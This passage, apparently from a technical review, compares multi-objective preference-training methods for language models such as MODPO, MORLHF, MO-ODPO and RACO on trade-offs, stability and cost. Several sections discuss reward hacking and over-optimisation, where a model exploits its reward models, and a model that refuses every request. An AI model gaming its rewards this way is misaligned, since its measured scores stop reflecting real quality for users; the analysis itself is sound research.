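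Small differences between the fronts are unreliable because of how the fronts were drawn. Each model was tested every tenth of an epoch, and results that were not on any front were left out. A three-epoch run can supply 30 candidates, so each front shows the best checkpoints from several runs, chosen after seeing the scores. A method whose results fluctuate more is more likely to produce a good point by chance. A developer who must choose a stopping point in advance may get a worse trade-off from either method.

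The second safety test used the original human labels with $\beta = 0.1$. GPT-4 judged harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness, because comparing answers to provocative prompts on helpfulness alone violated GPT-4's content policy. The measure was each model's win rate against the reference model. MODPO again had the better front. This is Zhou and colleagues' best evidence for MODPO, because neither judge supplied training rewards or labels. They acknowledge that they did not check the results with human raters.

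### MODPO against MORLHF on question answering

For question answering, Zhou and colleagues combined overall preference with relevance, factual accuracy or completeness, using $\beta = 0.5$. MODPO beat MORLHF in all three combinations at similar KL divergences. The gap was larger for relevance and accuracy than for completeness.

MORLHF should have had the advantage in this test, because the test scored responses with the same reward models that MORLHF trained on. MODPO never used the model of overall preference. It used only the reward model for relevance, accuracy or completeness, as part of its margin term.

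MORLHF's worse results therefore point to weak optimisation. Suppose MODPO's model has a weighted reward of 3.0, MORLHF's has 2.6, and both have a KL divergence of 2. With $\beta = 0.5$, their penalised rewards are 2.0 and 1.6. MORLHF trains to maximise this penalised reward, so its optimum must score at least 2.0, and a run that ends at 1.6 has stopped short of it. This explanation is inferred from the published fronts, which show rewards and KL divergence separately and not the penalised total.

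Zhou and colleagues suggest that MORLHF's gradients become noisier when it combines the discrete relevance and accuracy scores with the continuous preference scores. The gap between the two methods is smaller for completeness, which also has a continuous score, and this fits the explanation. However, the explanation does not account for the whole difference, because MORLHF still did worse than MODPO on completeness.

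The tests with three objectives also favour MODPO. In the test with random labels, both methods took all their information from the same three reward models, which also scored the results, yet MODPO's front dominated. When overall preference replaced completeness, MODPO won by a large margin. These results are good evidence that MODPO was easier to optimise on this task with Zhou and colleagues' settings. They give little indication of which method is better when PPO is well tuned.

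### MO-ODPO against reinforcement learning

Gupta and colleagues compared two conditioned models, each trained on its own samples. MO-ODPO turned reward scores into preference pairs, while the other method used the weighted scores directly in REINFORCE. Both models were trained for two epochs with the same batch size and learning rate. The tasks were Anthropic-HH, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR summaries, with rewards for quality and for agreement with the original post.

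They also made two model soups, one with REINFORCE and one with online DPO. Each component model trained for one epoch, so a pair took about as much training as one conditioned model.

MO-ODPO's front dominated those of the conditioned REINFORCE model and the REINFORCE soup on both tasks and at both model sizes. It did not dominate the front of the online DPO soup, which extended further at the ends because the soup reached the highest score on each single reward. The online DPO soup had worse trade-offs in the middle because each of its models did badly on the objective it had not trained on.

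This exception is also evidence for the DPO loss. The two soups differ only in how their component models were trained, and the models trained with online DPO scored higher on single objectives. The DPO loss's advantage over REINFORCE therefore does not depend on conditioning or on having several objectives.

Since models can exploit their training rewards, Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses. They weighted the two qualities 0.8 and 0.2, then swapped the weights. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and only verdicts that matched were counted. To win, a response had to be better on one quality and at least tie on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than its competitors', with larger leads on Anthropic-HH than on summaries. Its lowest win rate was against the conditioned REINFORCE model, so its advantage over reinforcement learning is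 at the small end of this range.

MO-ODPO was ahead even with the smaller PaLM 2 model, although the theory of limited models suggests that RLHF should do best with a small conditioned model. But the theory assumes that training reaches the optimum, and two epochs may be far too few for that. With rewards scaled roughly between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.01$, a reward gap of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the better response by about 22,000 at the RLHF optimum. The penalty hardly restricts either method, so the fronts mostly show how far each got in the available training time.

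MO-ODPO may reach better trade-offs because its labels don't depend on the size of the reward gap, whereas the REINFORCE update shrinks with the gap. This would speed up training when most gaps are small, but it can also make the model fit differences that are only noise in the reward models. Gupta and colleagues did not match the methods on KL divergence, so MO-ODPO may also have moved further from its starting point.

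### PPO against Multi-Action-Head DPO

Shen and colleagues added one reinforcement-learning baseline to their tests on helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Following *Safe RLHF*, they normalised the three rewards, combined them with equal weights, and optimised the result with PPO. The figures are means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
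| Base model | 0.5800 ± 0.0066 | 0.3042 ± 0.0066 | 0.1888 ± 0.0028 |
| DPO soup | 0.6128 ± 0.0013 | 0.3217 ± 0.0052 | 0.2153 ± 0.0041 |
| MODPO | 0.6175 ± 0.0017 | 0.3477 ± 0.0013 | 0.2325 ± 0.0033 |
| PPO on the weighted sum | 0.6764 ± 0.0033 | 0.2921 ± 0.0042 | 0.1460 ± 0.0044 |
| Multi-Action-Head DPO, mixed equally | 0.6389 ± 0.0035 | 0.3687 ± 0.0038 | 0.2478 ± 0.0074 |

PPO produced the most helpful model by a clear margin, but that model was slightly less honest than the base model and nearly a quarter less truthful. None of the other models dominates it, because none is as helpful. The PPO model does not dominate any of them either.

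The PPO model's result looks poor for equal weights. The plain average of its three scores is 0.372, above the base model's 0.358 but below MODPO's 0.399 and the mixed heads' 0.418. Normalising the rewards could explain this if it gave helpfulness more influence, but each point of helpfulness would have to count about 2.4 times as much as a point of honesty or truthfulness for the PPO model to beat MODPO on the normalised total. If normalisation doesn't explain the result, PPO again optimised its own objective poorly, assuming that it trained on the same reward models that scored the results.

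Shen and colleagues conclude that keeping the objectives separate gives a better balance than PPO on a single combined reward, but one PPO run at one weight vector is not enough to establish this. MODPO also combines the objectives with fixed weights, and it improved all three scores. A PPO run with more weight on truthfulness might also improve all three. It would also help to show whether PPO's whole front lies below the others or whether the tested model is at the helpful end of a good front.

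The pattern may also be due to the model exploiting the helpfulness reward. Helpfulness and truthfulness have a correlation of 0.49 in the evaluation data, so a model that became more helpful in the usual way should tend to become more truthful too. PPO instead raised helpfulness without raising truthfulness. Longer or more confident answers could have this effect by scoring higher on helpfulness and lower on truthfulness, but the scores alone are not enough to tell whether this happened.

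### Rewards-in-Context

Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which Yang, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses supervised fine-tuning instead of the DPO loss or reinforcement learning. It scores existing responses with a reward model for each objective, adds the scores to the prompt, and fine-tunes the language model to reproduce the responses. The model learns what responses with particular scores look like, so a user can ask for the scores they want. RiC then generates new responses for randomly chosen preferences and fine-tunes the model on the good ones.

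RiC provides a useful check on MORLHF because its developers were not promoting a DPO variant. Gupta and colleagues cite the RiC experiments as evidence that MODPO has limited success in aligning different objectives, but they give no figures for this and did not test MODPO themselves. In their tests, RiC had a competitive Pareto front but soon stopped improving, and MO-ODPO dominated it.

Liu, Xu and colleagues compared RiC with MORLHF at equal weights, using LLaMA-7B. Each cell lists the scores in the order of the objectives.

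| Task and objectives | MORLHF | RiC |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: quality, faithfulness | 0.78, −0.66 | 1.35, −0.21 |
| Summaries: quality, faithfulness, second quality model | 0.78, −0.66, 0.55 | 0.84, −0.25, 1.69 |
| Assistant: harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.31, 0.76 | 0.34, 2.00 |
| Assistant: harmlessness, helpfulness, humour | 0.31, 0.76, −0.35 | 0.03, 1.31, 0.65 |

RiC scored higher than MORLHF in nine of the ten comparisons. MORLHF again lost on the rewards it was supposed to maximise, this time in experiments by researchers whose own method can work with either approach. However, MORLHF's first two scores do not change when a third objective is added, although the third should take a third of the weight. Both tests seem to have used the same MORLHF model. If so, at least one test used a model that was not trained for its objectives. The comparison also did not match the methods on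 KL divergence, so RiC may have scored higher partly by moving further from the reference model.

### A comparison with ordinary DPO

In a separate test, Liu, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on UltraFeedback. MORLHF gave equal weight to four reward models, for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Their own method, PRO, adds a small network that predicts the weights for each prompt. To train this network, they scored the dataset's preferred responses with all four reward models and gave more weight to the objectives on which those responses scored highly. The main baselines were DPO and single-reward PPO.

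GPT-4o judged the results on three general benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted win rates, Arena-Hard figures are win rates, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.1% | 48.5% | 7.71 |
| DPO | 36.8% | 49.0% | 7.83 |
| PPO | 39.8% | 55.3% | 7.81 |
| MORLHF, equal weights | 44.8% | 44.2% | 7.20 |
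| MORLHF with PRO | 50.4% | 63.5% | 7.93 |

MORLHF with equal weights beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but did worse than supervised fine-tuning alone on the other two benchmarks. It beat DPO on all three when the weights were chosen for each prompt. Changing the weights made a bigger difference than switching from DPO to PPO. Liu, Xu and colleagues had a reason to want a large improvement over plain MORLHF, but the judge was independent of the training rewards, so the gain is unlikely to have come from exploiting a reward model.

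DPO had only overall preferences to learn from, so this comparison does not test its ability to handle several objectives. WPO, a better-developed DPO variant, reached 62.0% on Arena-Hard, close to MORLHF with PRO. The benchmarks measure general quality rather than trade-offs, so the results cannot show which method has the better Pareto front.

### Tuning, model size and missing comparisons

DPO variants have usually produced better trade-offs than MORLHF in direct tests. In two of these, Zhou and colleagues' real-label test and Gupta and colleagues' Gemini test, the judge had no part in training. A developer training a 7-billion-parameter model therefore has a reason to try a DPO variant first. However, reinforcement learning probably never reached its optimum in several of the tests, so the evidence does not show that its optimum is worse.

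A researcher can separate these possibilities after training by calculating the weighted reward minus the KL penalty for every model, using MORLHF's own reward models and the same $\beta$. If the MORLHF model has a lower total than a competitor, its training is unfinished or badly tuned, and the researcher should improve it before comparing fronts. If it has the highest total but an independent judge prefers the competitor, the problem lies in the reward models, and more PPO training would not help and could make the result worse.

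None of these comparisons includes GRPO or its multi-reward variants. Their results with REINFORCE and a standard PPO set-up may therefore understate what reinforcement learning can now achieve, especially where rewards have very different scales. GRPO has weaknesses with several rewards, so it would not necessarily do better, but any new comparison should include it.

The open models in these tests have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Gupta and colleagues used the smaller PaLM 2 models. Larger models should come closer to representing the optimum, which would remove one of RLHF's theoretical advantages over DPO. The quality of the reward models would then matter more. MODPO depends on them almost as much as MORLHF does, so with larger models the only remaining difference between the two could be how well each optimises the same rewards.

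## Which trains more stably

Zhou and colleagues present MODPO as more stable than MORLHF, and similar claims are common in work on DPO variants. In multi-objective training, these claims are based mainly on DPO's reputation for stability. Most experiments that measure stability leave out reinforcement learning, and those that include both DPO and reinforcement learning methods provide little evidence of how much training itself varies.

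Stability can mean that runs with different random seeds or slightly different settings end with similar scores, or that a model does not get worse with longer training. With several objectives, it can also mean that no objective dominates more than its weight justifies. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, if every run produces a model that refuses all requests, the results are repeatable, but harmlessness has dominated helpfulness.

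Takeover by one objective is hard to judge, because a low weight is supposed to cost an objective something. On a pair where quality and conciseness favour different summaries, a quality weight of 0.8 gives DPO loss weighting an optimum that prefers the better but longer summary 80% of the time. Conciseness should therefore get worse on such pairs, and a drop is no sign of instability. For an idea of what complete neglect looks like, Agnihotri and colleagues trained models by RLHF on one reward at a time and scored them on three:

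| Reward used in training | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Humour | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Harmlessness | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |

A multi-objective run with balanced weights that ends near one of these rows has collapsed onto one objective.

### The evidence for MODPO's stability

Zhou and colleagues argue that MODPO is about as stable as DPO because both losses fit the same labels and differ only in the weight and the margin. In an appendix, they plot how accurately each loss classifies the training pairs as training proceeds, and the two curves are similar.

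The plot has no curve for MORLHF, so evidence of any advantage over reinforcement learning has to come from research on DPO itself. In the introduction to their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues also credit DPO with better stability and list reward hacking and mode collapse (a loss of variety in the model's output) among the problems of reinforcement learning, but they don't compare training runs there. Gupta and colleagues call reinforcement learning potentially unstable and offline preference training prone to overfitting and collapse. They cite earlier work for the claim about offline training, and their own experiments include no offline preference method.

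Accuracy on training pairs is also a poor measure of stability. It keeps rising while a model memorises its labels, so an overfitting model appears to be improving. And it doesn't show which responses the model tends to write, because MODPO's classification includes the margin. In the earlier worked example, the correct MODPO model and a DPO model trained on helpfulness alone both predict that 73% of annotators will find the first response more helpful, but the DPO model almost always writes that response and the MODPO model almost never does.

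Zhou and colleagues' main experiments provide a little more evidence. Both methods produced usable fronts on the safety task at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Changing $\beta$ had a real effect on training, as MODPO's average KL divergence was about 3 at $\beta = 0.5$ and above 3.9 at $\beta = 0.1$. However, the paper lists the same learning rate for every method, so the experiments don't show how wide a range of rates each can tolerate. The runs behind each front differ in their weight vectors rather than their seeds. The plots also leave out checkpoints that were not on any front, which are the ones that would reveal a decline with longer training.

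### Dividing by a small weight

MODPO has one potential source of instability that DPO lacks. Its loss divides by $w_k$, the weight on the objective that supplies the labels, so a small weight inflates the logit. At the start of training, the strength with which a pair pushes the log-ratio difference towards its labelled winner is

$$\frac{\beta}{w_k}\,\sigma(m),$$

where $m$ is the margin. The table gives this strength for helpfulness labels with $\beta = 0.1$ and a harmlessness gap of 2 points between the responses.

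| Weight on helpfulness | Labelled winner is safer | Labelled winner is more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00000002 |

At a weight of 0.1, a pair's gradient is either 20 times as large as it would be in DPO or practically zero. Zhou and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which cancels much of the overall increase by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradients. But Adam cannot restore the influence of the pairs whose gradients are practically zero. If the labelled winner is safer in only a quarter of the pairs, about 16 pairs in a batch of 64 determine the early updates, which makes the gradient noisier.

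Near the optimum, the inflation may also make updates overshoot repeatedly. If an update changes the log-ratio difference by 1, the logit moves by 0.1 in DPO and by 1 in MODPO at a weight of 0.1. The MODPO loss then curves 100 times as sharply, so a step size that suits DPO may be too large.

Zhou and colleagues used weights as low as 0.1 in their question-answering tests, and MODPO still produced better Pareto fronts than MORLHF. They did not measure whether training was slower or noisier at that weight.

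A developer with preference pairs for every objective can avoid the problem by taking the labels from the objective with the largest weight. With two objectives, the divisor is then never below 0.5. Another possible remedy is to start training from the harmlessness model instead of the reference model, while keeping the reference model in the loss. With an implicit margin, the log-ratio difference $\Delta_\theta$ then starts at $\Delta_{\text{harm}}$, and the starting logit is

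$$\frac{\beta}{w_k}\big[\Delta_{\text{harm}}-(1-w_k)\Delta_{\text{harm}}\big]=\beta\,\Delta_{\text{harm}}.$$

This equals the harmlessness gap (−2 in the worked example) at every weight. Labels for either response then affect the first updates, and the optimum stays the same.

### Falling likelihood of preferred responses

The DPO loss depends only on how much the winner's log-probability has risen relative to the loser's. Suppose the winner's rises by 3 and the loser's falls by 2. The loss is the same as when the winner's falls by 3 and the loser's by 8, although in the second case the preferred response has become about 20 times less likely. Researchers call this drop in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. It can happen because similar responses share features, so an update that makes the loser less likely also affects the winner. It occurs in Song and colleagues'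 example with linear features, where the preferred response lost probability to one outside the dataset.

The displaced probability may go to a good response or a bad one. For example, if both responses to a dangerous prompt are refusals and annotators prefer the politer one, training could make refusals in general less likely.

Displacement is harder to detect in MODPO than in DPO because, with several objectives, the labelled winner should often become less likely. This is the case in the worked example, where the safer response has the higher weighted reward. The developer therefore has to track the probabilities of both responses. If both fall sharply, probability is moving to responses outside the dataset, and it is worth reading some of them. Neither training accuracy nor the held-out margin in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* can detect this, because both depend only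 on the ratio of the two probabilities.

Song and colleagues' HyPO experiment gives indirect evidence of the problem in a single-objective setting. The added KL penalty reduced divergence from the reference model while still raising the win rate, so ordinary DPO had drifted further than it needed to. They did not measure how much of that drift came from displacement.

An alternative remedy is to reward the likelihood of a good response directly. SLiC-HF, a method that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, uses the loss

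$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi(y^*\mid x).$$

The first part has no effect once the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by $\delta$. The second part raises the probability of $y^*$, a response from the fine-tuning data or the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model. In a multi-objective version, $y^*$ would need a high weighted score, since the labelled winner may be the more harmful response. The extra term would also change the optimum, so MODPO and MORLHF would no longer have the same one.

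MOPO is less prone to displacement because it imitates responses from the dataset, giving more weight to better ones, and does not directly lower any response's probability. Agnihotri and colleagues tested it on a toy problem with three responses, one of which never appeared in the comparisons. As they weakened the KL penalty, MOPO made the unseen response less likely. They also claim that MOPO overfits less than DPO-style methods, but this toy problem is weak evidence for that.

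### Overfitting to fixed labels

If each pair has a single label, training can always lower the DPO loss further by making the labelled winner more likely relative to the loser. With $\beta = 0.1$, predicting that 99% of annotators will prefer the winner requires a log-ratio difference of 46, which multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by about $10^{20}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is about 10,000.

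In MODPO, the damage depends on the weight. Suppose the model in the worked example memorises a label for the more helpful response and predicts a 99% preference for it instead of the correct 73%:

| Weight on helpfulness | Correct log-ratio difference | After overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +10 | +46 |
| 0.5 | −5 | +13 |
| 0.1 | −17 | −13 |

At equal weights, overfitting reverses the result, so the model favours the more harmful response. At a weight of 0.1, overfitting changes little because the helpfulness labels have so little influence. So although a small weight makes MODPO harder to optimise, it limits the harm from overfitting to the labels.

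MORLHF would learn the same errors as MODPO if its helpfulness reward model overfitted the preference data in the same way. But a developer using MORLHF can stop training the reward model when accuracy on held-out pairs stops improving, then train the language model for as long as necessary. MODPO fits the preferences and trains the language model in a single run, so stopping early to avoid overfitting may leave the model short of the right balance between objectives. The usual safeguards against overfitting are a larger $\beta$, fewer passes over the data and checks on held-out pairs.

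Online DPO avoids repeated passes over the same responses. But MO-ODPO still treats even small differences between reward scores as certain preferences, so it can overfit to the reward models' errors instead of the annotators' errors.

### Over-optimisation in both families

Over-optimisation occurs when a model's score on the training objective keeps rising while its real quality stalls or falls. Both families are vulnerable because a low $\beta$ magnifies errors in the rewards. If a harmlessness reward model overrates some type of response by 1 point and the two objectives have equal weights, the shared optimum of MORLHF and MODPO multiplies the odds of that response by 148 at $\beta = 0.1$, but by only 2.7 at $\beta = 0.5$.

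Reinforcement learning can generate a type of response that the dataset lacks and reinforce it because the reward models score it too highly. MODPO can learn its margin reward models' mistakes on the responses in the dataset, but it cannot search for new mistakes.

The clearest measurement for reinforcement learning is Bai and colleagues' test with two reward models, whose scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples. Shen and colleagues' PPO model may be a multi-objective case of this, since it became more helpful than any competitor but nearly a quarter less truthful than its base model. They did not track scores during training, so the objectives could also have been poorly balanced from the start.

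Gupta and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 for both MO-ODPO and reinforcement learning, and reported no significant reward hacking with either. This observation is informal, but their separate test with Gemini as the judge makes severe reward hacking by MO-ODPO less likely. A stronger KL penalty reduces the risk in both families of methods. Scoring the model with a second reward model or an outside judge at several points during training shows when to stop.

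### Noisy and unequal rewards

Reinforcement learning estimates each update from a limited number of sampled responses, so noisy scores make the updates noisy. In the question-answering task, the relevance and accuracy models gave each part of a sentence +1 or −1. A tiny change of wording could therefore move the total score by 2, while a real improvement that did not cross the threshold left it unchanged.

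Sampling noise can hide small improvements during training. As a rough example, suppose an answer has ten parts, each scoring +1 if it is free of errors and −1 if it is not, with an independent 90% chance of being free of errors. The average total is 8, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. If training raises the chance to 91%, the average rises to 8.2, and reliably distinguishing the two models takes roughly 700 answers from each. A single batch of 64 is too small to show the improvement. MODPO uses the same kind of scores in its margin, but each response in the dataset keeps a fixed score throughout training, so sampling adds no further noise.

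Zhou and colleagues suggest that this noise caused MORLHF's weaker results on relevance and accuracy, but they did not test this separately. A direct test would train MORLHF twice on the same objective, once with the +1 and −1 scores and once with the classifier's probabilities. Using probabilities would also be a simple way to reduce the noise, as would using larger batches or more responses per prompt.

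There is good evidence that unequal reward scales cause a more serious failure. Ichihara and colleagues' translation model stopped writing Japanese when the more variable reward dominated training, and normalising each reward separately nearly doubled the model's win rate.

The imbalance can also change during a run, even if the developer's weights stay fixed. In the earlier example of two equally weighted rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the second dominates the training signal. If the model then masters the second objective and that reward's standard deviation falls to 1, its correlation with the signal drops from 0.98 to 0.71.

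MODPO's balance does not drift this way, because its margin comes from frozen models and fixed responses. However, a badly scaled margin reward model gives the wrong balance throughout training. Methods that use only labels avoid reward scales, but their gradients for different objectives can still differ in size. In RACO's summarisation tests with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction put a large weight on the objective the developer cared about less when it was not clipped, and clipping prevents this.

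### What the multi-objective experiments measured

| Experiment | What varied | Measure | Reinforcement learning included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, training curves | Training time | Accuracy on training pairs | No |
| Zhou and colleagues, safety fronts | $\beta$ | Rewards and KL divergence | Yes |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Repeated runs; two MOPO settings | Reward-model scores | Not for several objectives at once |
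| Gupta and colleagues | One to three epochs | Training rewards | No |
| *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* | Size of the correction; clipping | Margins on held-out pairs | No |

Agnihotri and colleagues ran each method five times on five base models and four pairs of objectives. The standard deviations of the scores averaged between 0.03 and 0.04 for all six methods, including MODPO and both versions of MOPO, so no method was clearly more repeatable than the others. They differed more between base models, averaging about 0.05 across methods for phi-1.5, the smallest model, and 0.03 for Zephyr-7B. The doubts about how they implemented MODPO apply here too.

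Shen and colleagues' three-run results compare MODPO directly with PPO, but the variation between runs probably doesn't measure training stability. The standard deviations are 0.003 to 0.004 for PPO and 0.001 to 0.003 for MODPO, but they reach 0.007 for the base model, which had no preference training that could vary between runs. The base model's variation must come from generating and scoring responses, which may also explain most of the variation in the other models. There is therefore no good measurement to support the claim that MODPO varies less than MORLHF across training seeds.

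Gupta and colleagues provide the best evidence about longer training. They trained MO-ODPO and Rewards-in-Context, the supervised method that puts reward scores in the prompt, for one to three epochs on summaries. After one epoch, MO-ODPO already had higher rewards, but changing the weights in the prompt had little effect on its scores. More training widened the range of its scores considerably. Rewards-in-Context covered a wide range early and then stopped improving. The pattern was similar on Anthropic-HH.

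MO-ODPO's scores on its training rewards did not decline within three epochs. Over-optimisation would look the same at first, so ruling it out would require an outside judge at each epoch. Gupta and colleagues also do not report scores by epoch for their reinforcement-learning baseline, which might have improved just as steadily.

The tests of hyperparameter settings are similarly one-sided. Agnihotri and colleagues varied MOPO's lag interval, which determines how often the reference model changes, and the factor that relaxes its floors. Llama-3.1-8B still performed well even when these were poorly chosen. They call the relaxation factor $\beta$, but it does not control the KL penalty, so the test does not measure sensitivity to that penalty.

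Small changes to RACO's correction size $c$ had little effect on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, though higher values made the summaries slightly better and longer. The values used for other models were up to twice as large, so $c$ will probably need to be tuned again for a new base model. Neither study tested a competing method in a similar way, so the results suggest that MOPO and RACO are fairly robust near their chosen settings, but not that they are more robust than MODPO or reinforcement learning.

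## What each approach costs

The cost of a method includes labels, reward models and trial runs as well as the final training run, and some methods also make every response more expensive once the model is in use. MODPO is cheaper than MORLHF in most of these respects. But it needs a separate model for each balance between the objectives, so other methods become cheaper than MODPO as the number of balances grows.

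### The costs side by side

The table compares the methods for $K$ objectives and $N$ different balances. Its memory column gives rough estimates for two objectives, assuming every model has 7 billion parameters. A frozen model takes 2 bytes per parameter, or 14 GB. Fully training a model with the Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB, because training also requires storing gradients, running averages and a more precise copy of the parameters. The estimates leave out the memory for processing the text.

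| Method | Labels | Reward models | New responses in training | Training memory | Language-model runs | Extra cost at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF with PPO | Pairs or scores for each objective | $K$ | Yes | 266 GB | $N$ | None |
| MODPO | Pairs for one objective, pairs or scores for the rest | $K-1$ | No | 140 GB | $N$ | None |
| DPO loss weighting | Pairs for each objective | None | No | 126 GB | $N$ | None |
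| RACO | Pairs with a label for every objective | None | No | 140 GB | $N$ | None |
| MO-ODPO | Pairs or scores for each objective | $K$ | Two per prompt | 154 GB | 1 | A few prompt tokens |
| DPO soup | Pairs for each objective | None | No | 126 GB | $K$ | One merge per balance |
| Multi-Action-Head DPO | Pairs for each objective | None | No | 134 GB | 1 | Up to $K-1$ extra output layers |

A rewarded soup also needs only $K$ runs, but each of them is a reinforcement-learning run with its own reward model.

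The critic accounts for 112 GB of MORLHF's total because it trains alongside the language model. The offline methods can use less memory than the table shows. They train on fixed responses, so the developer can run the frozen models once, store the results and unload those models before training starts. MODPO then needs 112 GB. MORLHF and MO-ODPO have to keep their frozen models loaded because they score new responses throughout training. Those frozen models can take more memory than a small language model. For example, Gupta and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS reward models even when they trained the smaller PaLM 2 XXS.

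LoRA greatly reduces the memory needed for training. Zhou and colleagues added rank-64 matrices to four parts of each attention layer, for a total of about 67 million trainable parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model. The model in training then takes about 15 GB instead of 112 GB, and it can serve as the reference model when the added matrices are switched off. The memory differences in the table therefore matter most for full fine-tuning, which RACO's developers used on eight H200 GPUs.

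### Labels and gradients

RACO computes every objective's loss on the same batch, so each pair needs a label for every objective. This doesn't necessarily require more judgements, since two objectives with 10,000 labels each take 20,000 judgements whether or not the labels concern the same responses. But the developer can't simply combine existing datasets, which usually cover different responses for different objectives, and adding an objective requires labelling every old pair for it. Gupta and colleagues describe collecting such labels as laborious and probably expensive, even with an AI model as the annotator.

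Some labels are free, such as the conciseness labels in RACO's summarisation tests. RACO could probably also take each gradient from a separate dataset, because its update rule doesn't require the pairs to match, but its developers did not test this.

RACO's other, less obvious drawback is that it needs one gradient per objective. Computing a gradient takes roughly twice the work of the forward pass that produces the model's probabilities. If the forward pass counts as 1 unit, a step of DPO loss weighting takes 3 units, because it needs only the gradient of the combined loss. RACO can share the forward pass between objectives, so a step takes 5 units for two objectives and 9 for four. The correction itself adds little work. These figures are estimates, because *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* does not report training times.

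Loss weighting takes little compute only when the labels share the same pairs. Both losses then depend on the same log-ratio difference, so each pair needs only one pass. With two separate datasets of 10,000 pairs, each loss-weighting run processes 20,000 pairs, while a MODPO run processes only the 10,000 for the labelled objective. A developer who trains several models on separate datasets may therefore use more compute with loss weighting than with MODPO, even though loss weighting needs no reward model.

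### MODPO's measured advantage

Zhou and colleagues timed MODPO and MORLHF on A100 GPUs, using 7-billion-parameter models and LoRA. The figures are GPU hours for one language model.

| Task | MODPO | MORLHF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 ± 0.1 | 13.8 ± 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Question answering | 9.4 ± 0.2 | 34.0 ± 0.5 | 3.6 |

They trained on eight GPUs, so a safety model took about half an hour with MODPO and an hour and three quarters with MORLHF.

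Much of the difference probably comes from text generation. MORLHF generates its responses one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the network that can't start until the previous one is finished. The length limits allowed responses of about 128 tokens in the safety task and 400 in question answering. MODPO instead processes a whole existing response in a single pass.

The measurement excludes the time spent training reward models. MODPO's margin reward model is trained once and reused across runs, so its share of the GPU time per model falls as the number of models grows. If fitting any reward model takes 4 GPU hours, the same as a MODPO run, then a single balance between helpfulness and harmlessness takes 8 GPU hours with MODPO and about 22 with MORLHF, a ratio of 2.7. On the same assumption, the six weight vectors in the safety experiments take 24 GPU hours with MODPO,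 because an implicit margin reward model doubles as one of the six language models. MORLHF takes about 91, a ratio of 3.8. Public reward models would save GPU time with either method. For question answering, MODPO needed no new reward model, while MORLHF still needed one for overall preference.

The cost comparison also leaves out trial runs. Including them would probably favour MODPO, which has fewer settings to tune. Trying three values of $\beta$ on the safety task would take 12 GPU hours with MODPO. With MORLHF, also trying three clipping ranges for each value of $\beta$ would take nine runs, or 124 GPU hours.

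Another limitation is that both methods were set to three epochs, so the figures compare the time for a fixed amount of training, not the time each method takes to reach a given quality.

### Reinforcement learning without a critic

The MORLHF figures are for PPO. Newer algorithms such as GRPO have no critic, which would reduce the memory estimate for MORLHF from 266 GB to 154 GB, the same as for MO-ODPO. They also save the time spent training one. Text-generation software has also become faster, which helps online methods more than offline ones.

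However, dropping the critic might not have saved much computation in this experiment. Zhou and colleagues list a weight for the critic's loss among their PPO settings. Such a weight is most useful when the critic shares a network with the language model, in which case the critic adds little computation.

GRPO requires generating more text because it compares several responses to each prompt. With groups of eight, one pass over the 8,000 training prompts in the safety task would produce 64,000 responses, compared with 8,000 at one response per prompt. Unless training needs far fewer prompts as a result, generating the extra text could use more compute than dropping the critic saves.

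Sampling probably affects the compute needed more than the choice of loss does. Gupta and colleagues chose settings that needed similar compute, and in these MO-ODPO trained for no more epochs than the conditioned REINFORCE model. MO-ODPO therefore probably needs more compute per run than MODPO, despite its DPO loss.

Until someone times GRPO against MODPO on current hardware, the ratio of 3.5 is best read as MODPO's advantage over one PPO set-up. That comparison would show how much of the gap remains with GRPO. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) mentions GRPO among recent alternatives to PPO but does not time it.

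### How the number of runs grows

If the weights change in steps of $1/m$, the number of combinations for $K$ objectives, and so the number of runs for a method with fixed weights, is

$$\binom{m+K-1}{K-1}.$$

The table uses steps of 0.1, so $m=10$, and the GPU hours per model from the safety task. It leaves out reward models and assumes a run takes the same number of GPU hours however many objectives there are. This favours MORLHF, which must run another reward model on every response for each added objective.

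| Objectives | Combinations | MODPO, GPU hours | MORLHF, GPU hours | Runs for a soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 44 | 152 | 2 |
| 3 | 66 | 264 | 911 | 3 |
| 4 | 286 | 1,144 | 3,947 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 4,004 | 13,814 | 5 |

Training the 66 models for three objectives on eight GPUs would take 33 hours with MODPO and almost five days with MORLHF. At a fixed step size, each new objective multiplies the number of models by a smaller factor (6, then 4.3, then 3.5). This growth is slightly slower than the exponential growth Gupta and colleagues describe, but the practical problem is the same.

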